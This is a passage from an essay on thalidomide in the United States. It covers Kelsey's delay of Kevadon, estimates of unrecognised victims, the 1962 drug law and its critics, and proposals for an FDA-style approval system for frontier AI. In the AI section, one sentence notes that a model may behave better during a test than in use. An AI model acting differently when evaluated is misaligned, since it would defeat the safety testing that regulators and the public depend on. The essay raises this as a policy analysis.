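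Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the drug harmed at least ten times as many people as previously thought, according to Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S.* She drew on FDA files, court records and a nationwide search for survivors. By her account, the FDA refused for years to recognise a case if the mother's doctor was not on Merrell's list, even though it knew that listed doctors had passed samples on. The documents published by The New York Times support part of this. Inspectors did drop cases for that reason, and they dropped the case of the man who gave his pills to his daughter, although they had concluded that thalidomide harmed her child.

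Her best evidence comes from Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters. Jean Grover was born at the city's Jewish Hospital in August 1962 with severely shortened arms and legs. The only pills her mother remembered taking came from her doctor, and she believed they were vitamins. Grover learned in her fifties that about five babies with similar limbs had been born at the same hospital that year. Kelsey had complained in a 1962 memo that a Cincinnati hospital with five such births was denying any connection with thalidomide. Before that, when the German researcher H. Weicker asked American medical centres about the defect, only the one in Cincinnati reported cases. He discounted them because he wrongly believed thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States. A cluster of such a rare defect in the company's home city, in the right year, is very unlikely to be chance.

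Vanderbes has better evidence for several dozen cases than for hundreds. US Thalidomide Survivors represents about a hundred people born between 1957 and 1964, many of whom found one another through social media because their bodies were alike. Phocomelia also occurs without thalidomide, and more than 30 million Americans were born in those years, so some people with similar limbs must have had another cause. The group estimates that 40 per cent of affected babies died in infancy. If so, a hundred survivors would imply more than 160 births, and most of the mothers would have to be women whom the inspectors never found, or who got the drug from abroad or from the earlier trial. That is possible, given how freely doctors shared the samples.

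A prescription record or a doctor's list of patients would settle an individual claim, but few of these records survive. Canada's compensation programme instead decides claims on probability. Its assessors first check whether the applicant's birth date and injuries fit thalidomide taken in the first three months of pregnancy. They then apply a diagnostic algorithm based on the drug's known patterns of damage. Finally, a committee of medical and legal experts weighs the remaining evidence, which can include genetic tests for inherited conditions. To estimate how many Americans were harmed, researchers could compare Merrell's shipments with birth records to see whether limb defects rose near the doctors who received the most tablets.

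### No prosecution, and a late bill

In October 1962 the FDA told its field offices to collect affidavits from doctors, search birth records and find former drug salesmen who might talk. In July 1963 it asked the Justice Department to prosecute Richardson-Merrell on 24 counts, including selling an unapproved drug and claiming that it was safe. The department replied in September 1964 that prosecution was "neither warranted nor desirable". It wrote that Kevadon had harmed one baby in the United States, which someone marked "Not correct" in the margin of the FDA's copy of the letter.

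The mistake mattered, though whether Merrell had illegally promoted an unapproved drug should not have depended on the number of injured babies. Vanderbes argues that the lack of a criminal case also made it harder for families to sue. Gwen Riechmann is one of the 17 recognised cases. Her parents sued in 1964 and settled four years later on condition that they not discuss the case, and they did not discuss it even with her. Most of the others learned of the possible cause long after the deadline to sue.

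The United States has never compensated its survivors. Representative Jefferson Van Drew of New Jersey introduced a bill to do so on 28 October 2025, and the House sent it to nine committees (GovInfo, *Thalidomide Survivors Compensation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would pay each eligible survivor $150,000 once, while Canada pays C$250,000 and then up to C$100,000 a year. BillTrack50 summarises the bill as requiring medical documents that prove exposure, which people in Grover's position do not have. According to Congress.wiki's *Thalidomide Survivors Compensation Act of 2025*, a review panel would decide whether thalidomide had caused the injury, and Congress would have to provide the money each year. Eligibility would depend largely on whether the panel accepted probability, as Canada's does.

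US Thalidomide Survivors admitted in *We Have a Bill H.R. 5865* that it had not got what it wanted, but its members are ageing and did not want to start again with a new sponsor. The group was still seeking action on the bill at its 2026 conference in Washington.

### What a year of sales might have done

If Kelsey had let the first sixty days run out, Merrell would have had about a year of sales before the German withdrawal. West German figures give a rough idea of the harm that Americans avoided.

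The number of German victims is itself uncertain. Taussig's estimate of up to 6,000 serves here as the high figure, and half of that as an assumed low one. The United States had about 4.3 times as many births a year as West Germany. The remaining question is how quickly Americans would have taken to the drug:

- In the low case, 3,000 German babies were affected, and the first year of American sales matched a slow German start that accounted for a tenth of the harm. That gives about 1,300 American babies.
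- In the high case, 6,000 German babies were affected, and American sales reached the average German level at once, so that one year did a quarter of the harm of Germany's four. That gives about 6,500.

Merrell sold Kevadon in Canada for almost a year, and Time reported at least 56 deformed babies there by August 1962. The United States had about nine times as many births, which suggests that comparable sales would have led to around 500 cases. The Canadian count was also incomplete, because some women who had taken the drug had not yet given birth.

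A reasonable range is therefore 500 to 6,500 babies, and the Canadian comparison makes the lower half more likely. West Germans could buy thalidomide over the counter for much of the period, while Americans would probably have needed a prescription. But Merrell had already introduced the drug to more than a thousand doctors and might have sold it faster than Grünenthal did at first. Merrell might also have kept selling it after the German withdrawal, as it did in Canada until the authorities asked it to stop in March 1962. A similar delay in the United States would have added roughly a quarter to the harm.

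## How did the refusal become the model of a regulator saying no, and what do critics answer?

Most Americans first heard of Kelsey on 15 July 1962, when Morton Mintz told her story on the front page of the Washington Post, four months after Merrell had withdrawn its application. Within three months, the President had given her a medal and Congress had passed a drug law that had been stalled for years.

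### The summer of 1962

The article came at a good time for Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. Hooper and Henderson (2024) write in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that Kefauver persuaded the press to take up thalidomide when the issue might have faded, since the drug had never gone on sale in the United States. They are hostile to the law that followed, but Kelsey's account is similar on this point. She remembered that the recall had drawn the attention of people who were already pressing for drug reform.

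President Kennedy opened his news conference on 1 August with thalidomide. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1962), he said Kelsey had "spared us this terrible human tragedy" and announced that congressional negotiators had voted that day to enlarge the FDA's staff by 25 per cent. He also said that no country had a better food and drug law than the United States, but that the law needed strengthening. Both claims were defensible, because the 1938 Act had kept Kevadon out of pharmacies but had also let Merrell hand it out to about 20,000 people.

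Six days later Kelsey received the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. The other five recipients included the director of Project Mercury, which had put John Glenn into orbit that year, and a former ambassador to Moscow. The citation, printed in *Remarks Upon Presenting the President's Awards for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service* (1962), praised her "exceptional judgment in evaluating a new drug for safety for human use" and her "steadfast confidence in her professional decision", and said she had "prevented a major tragedy of birth deformities in the United States".

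That last phrase describes a firmer act than the one in the file, since Kelsey had never made a final decision on Kevadon.

Kelsey later said that Kefauver's group had sent her name to the President. The year's list of recipients was already public when she was added, only two or three weeks before the ceremony. That puts her nomination within days of Mintz's article. She saw herself as accepting the medal for many federal workers, because the review "was really a team effort", and said, "I guess one person had to be singled out." Lee Geismar and Jiro Oyama, who had read the chemistry and the animal studies, were not among the six recipients.

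### What Congress changed

Kefauver first focused on drug prices. He thought that patients were paying too much and that advertising misled them, and he wanted to shorten patents and make companies prove that their products worked. On 19 July 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version of his bill that he and Kennedy both considered too weak.

Hooper and Henderson write that Kennedy had opposed Kefauver's bill only weeks earlier. But he had sent Congress his own recommendations on drug law in March, before thalidomide became a public scandal. At the news conference he backed a separate bill from Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas, which would let the government pull a drug off the market at once if it was an immediate hazard. The 1938 Act required the FDA to hold a hearing first.

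Kefauver then added provisions that the FDA had drafted with thalidomide in mind. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October as Kelsey looked on. Hooper and Henderson call Kefauver an opportunist, and he did use thalidomide to rescue a bill he already wanted. But by the time the bill passed, according to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress had removed most of the measures he had sought to increase price competition.

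The changes that bear most directly on Kevadon came partly from the law and partly from FDA regulations issued under it in 1963:

| | Under the 1938 Act | After 1962–63 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected | Only with FDA approval, with 180 days for the review |
| Evidence | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, the latter from well-controlled studies |
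| Tests on people | No notice to the FDA needed | Notice before testing, names of investigators, yearly reports |
| Patients' consent | Left to the doctor | Required, with some exceptions |

Companies also had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale. The FDA gained more control over factories and prescription drug advertising, and it had to review whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked. Senator Jacob Javits added the consent rule late, after questioning the FDA commissioner about consent in August.

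Kelsey became chief of the new Investigational Drug Branch, where she and about a dozen physicians judged whether companies could safely begin testing drugs on people. They started with two or three hundred notices, and by the mid-1970s the FDA was receiving six to nine hundred a year. Despite the rules, companies soon distributed another experimental drug, the solvent DMSO, to doctors with too little control, and the FDA again learned afterwards who had it. From 1967 Kelsey worked in a unit that inspected the researchers themselves. By December 1990 the FDA had listed 71 researchers as ineligible to test new drugs.

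### How the story strengthened the FDA

Kelsey's admirers have a good case. She held out under pressure, and the delay probably spared at least several hundred American babies.

The episode also gave the FDA authority that a statute alone could not provide. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the agency's power comes from its reputation with the companies, doctors, politicians and members of the public who watch it. The Kelsey story gave all of them a reason to side with the FDA against an impatient company. In the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), agency historian John Swann says that after 1962 the public came to expect the government to protect it from bad drugs.

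Companies had their own reasons to care what the agency thought of them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug maker earns most from its newest products, so it will soon need another approval, which may take longer if reviewers distrust it. Because the agency can withhold approval, it can also set testing standards that companies must meet before they can sell. The agency was weaker in 1960, and Merrell could plan its Christmas sales before the review had finished.

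Inside the FDA, Kelsey became part of how the staff saw their work. At a federal workshop recorded in NIH's *Thalidomide* (1997), Louis Morris, an FDA official, said the library of the agency's drug centre had a picture of Kelsey receiving her award from Kennedy. He knew critics thought thalidomide was the staff's reason for keeping drugs off the market, but said he had never understood the picture that way. To him it was a reminder that the FDA's decisions had huge consequences for patients and the country.

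The workshop's subject partly supports him. Officials, doctors and a drug company had met to discuss how patients could use thalidomide without exposing a fetus to it, and the drug has since become a treatment for complications of leprosy and for some cancers. Morris also reported an early survey in which about two-thirds of people over 45 could at least partly say what thalidomide was, compared with about a third of younger people. The picture therefore preserved a story that much of the public had never learned.

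### The cost of delay

Critics argue that FDA officials lean towards delay because the victims of delay are harder to identify than those of a harmful drug. Reporters can ask who approved a drug that harmed people, but patients who die while a good drug is held up die of a disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Kennedy made a similar point at the award ceremony, when he said that a government employee's failure becomes "the greatest news".

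Hooper and Henderson say that an agency that cared only about avoiding dangerous drugs could wait for consumers in other countries to discover the problems. The Kevadon case fits this description well, because doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the birth defects from cases among their own patients.

The best-known attempt to measure how much the 1962 drug law reduced the number of new drugs is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He projected how many the FDA would have approved after 1962 if earlier patterns had continued. According to Hooper and Henderson, the actual number was 61 per cent lower. Peltzman also concluded that the law had acted more like an arbitrary quota on all new drugs than a filter for bad ones.

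The fall in new drugs was large, but estimating how much of it the law caused requires an assumption about what would have happened without it. Companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide anyway, and chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries. A count of drugs also gives a copy of an existing sedative the same weight as a cure. When the FDA asked companies in 1963 to file notices for drugs already in trials or withdraw them, they withdrew a quarter. Grant Liddle, who represented a society of clinical researchers, guessed that most of these had low commercial priority. Some may still have been medically useful, since a drug for a rare disease can help patients even if it earns its maker little.

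Comparisons between countries avoid part of this problem, because scientists everywhere had much the same knowledge. In the 1970s the clinical pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna argued that good new drugs were reaching Americans later than patients elsewhere, which they called the "drug lag". Participants in that debate praised Britain's system, which was more flexible about proof of effectiveness and monitored drugs more closely after they went on sale. But Britain also required companies to obtain a licence before selling a drug, so its example supports faster or more flexible review and gives little support for having no review.

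Hooper and Henderson go further than this evidence allows when they suggest that Americans may now have about 60 per cent fewer good new drugs. They apply Peltzman's estimate for the decade after 1962 to the present, and assume that good drugs disappeared at the same rate as the rest. They also report that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. A law passed in 1962 could explain a jump in costs, but it cannot explain decades of growth unless the FDA also kept raising its demands.

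Kevadon is a poor test of the critics' argument because Americans already had other sleeping pills. Its main advantage over them was that it was safer in an overdose, so having it during the delay could have saved some lives. A year's delay to the first effective drug for a fatal disease would have done far more harm, and Kelsey's experience with Kevadon doesn't show how a reviewer should weigh that harm.

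### Did thalidomide justify the new law?

Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe. Hooper and Henderson argue that Congress responded to a safety disaster with a rule about effectiveness, although the FDA could already have rejected the drug under the 1938 Act. They are right about that rule. Kelsey held up Kevadon without it, so her case cannot show that the FDA needed it. The case also undercuts FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg's claim, made on the 1962 law's fiftieth anniversary, that the law had stopped the agency from being a "helpless bystander".

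But Hooper and Henderson's further claim, that the law had almost nothing to do with the thalidomide tragedy, is wrong about the harm in the United States. About half of the cases the FDA recognised came from Merrell's samples. The law's new rules on testing and consent dealt with the failures behind those cases. It also ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had missed a deadline.

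The effectiveness rule needs a different defence. A reviewer who does not know how much good a drug does cannot say how much risk is acceptable. The rule also makes companies find out how much good their drugs do. The introduction to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. Hooper and Henderson answer that doctors and patients can learn whether a drug helps by trying it. But controlled trials exist to deal with a problem they concede, which is that even when a patient gets better, nobody can be sure the drug was responsible.

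Doctors sometimes find new uses for drugs by accident. Kelsey recalled that a doctor in Israel gave thalidomide to leprosy patients who could not sleep and found that it relieved their pain and healed their sores. But Revlimid, a modified form of thalidomide and the critics' best example of a valuable drug, reached American patients under the post-1962 rules.

Another objection is that even the new law would have let thalidomide through. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that companies did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and that an average-sized application might have missed such an infrequent harm in newborns. That may be true of a routine application, but the harm was infrequent only because few women in a typical trial would have been in early pregnancy. It was common among women who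 took thalidomide at that stage, and Kelsey had asked for records of women who took it throughout pregnancy.

Hooper and Henderson's most personal charge is that Kelsey delayed Kevadon because she had lost some of Merrell's papers and did not want to admit it. They cite Solomon Steiner, who they say worked with her at the drug company Lederle Laboratories after her long career at the FDA. The story is second-hand and doesn't fit the record well. Kelsey listed specific faults in the studies in her letters and memos, and the other reviewers also found faults. In interviews that ran into the early 1990s, when she was in her late seventies, she was still describing her current work at the FDA, so the job at Lederle would have come very late in her life.

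The case is still used in arguments about drug policy. In *RFK Jr.'s Thalidomide Gambit*, Paul Offit (2026) cites it against Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who has said that Americans should be free to take experimental drugs. By that reasoning, Offit writes, the FDA should have let the public decide about thalidomide. He misdates the refusal to 1957, three years before Merrell applied, and attributes it to a lack of studies in pregnant women, a question Kelsey raised only in 1961. He also omits the history that would most help his argument, that thousands of Americans took thalidomide as an experimental drug, many without knowing it and so without freely choosing to.

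### Kelsey in the debate over AI

Since 2023, the FDA has also been a model for people who want governments to approve frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) before companies release it. That year Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a congressional hearing that he would create an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI".

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system and includes a photograph of Kelsey. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to start. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only after passing. Salvador took most of this from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, so Kelsey appears mainly as a symbol.

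The caption to Kelsey's photograph says she discovered the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, but Salvador's own text credits a laboratory of the American Medical Association. Kelsey did work on the animal experiments in Chicago that year as a graduate student, so the caption exaggerates a real contribution. Like most retellings, it also says she "rejected" the thalidomide application.

Others use thalidomide as a warning about acting too late. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents it as a result of too little regulation, and says the 1962 amendments ensured that such a disaster would not happen again. No law can ensure that, and the United States already reviewed new drugs for safety before then. The better comparison is between the United States and West Germany, which had no effective drug law.

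*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also cites thalidomide as a case in which oversight followed disaster. Instead of a licence, it proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information examine AI companies' safety claims, so that the companies are not "checking their own homework". Kevadon is a good example of this problem, because the FDA relied on Merrell's own list of investigators and missed more than a thousand doctors.

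Carpenter and Ezell make the most careful comparison, and they take no position on whether approval works well even for drugs. They describe a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This works only if the regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and whether the tests took place, and if the tests measure the relevant dangers.

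Frontier AI meets these conditions less well than drugs do. A molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A shelved drug does little harm, but thieves could copy and use an unreleased model. Toxicologists know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it occurs. AI testers often look for failures that somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better during a test than in use.

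Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out an approval system for AI, and the history of Kevadon supports their view. In 1960 the FDA could not see most of Merrell's testing either, and standard animal studies did not test for birth defects. Congress and the agency created some of the conditions for effective drug approval only after 1962. Regulators might do the same for AI, for instance by detecting unreported models through the large data centres needed to train them.

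Opponents of an FDA for AI have also borrowed the drug-delay argument. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medicine, because the model might speed up work across the economy. It adds that large companies can pay for lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The harm from delaying a particular model depends on how much it adds to those already on sale, just as the harm from delaying Kevadon depended on what other sleeping pills were available.

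In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) opposed a reported White House plan for a veto over new AI models, citing the FDA's delays. In July, a commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that an executive order on frontier AI might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Companies had withheld models and re-released them after government evaluation, and outsiders did not know what standard the models had failed or met. This is a stronger complaint than delay alone. Kelsey, by contrast, told Merrell what was missing, though the company disliked her letters.

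Congress has not yet settled the matter. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The day before that report, Senator Adam Schiff of California called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced one.

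The difference between letting officials block an AI model and requiring their approval is similar to the difference between the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. If officials can only block a model, a company can release it while they are still deciding, much as Merrell could have sold Kevadon if Kelsey had missed the 60-day deadline. If the law requires approval, the company has to wait for an answer, and a slow regulator hurts the company and its customers.
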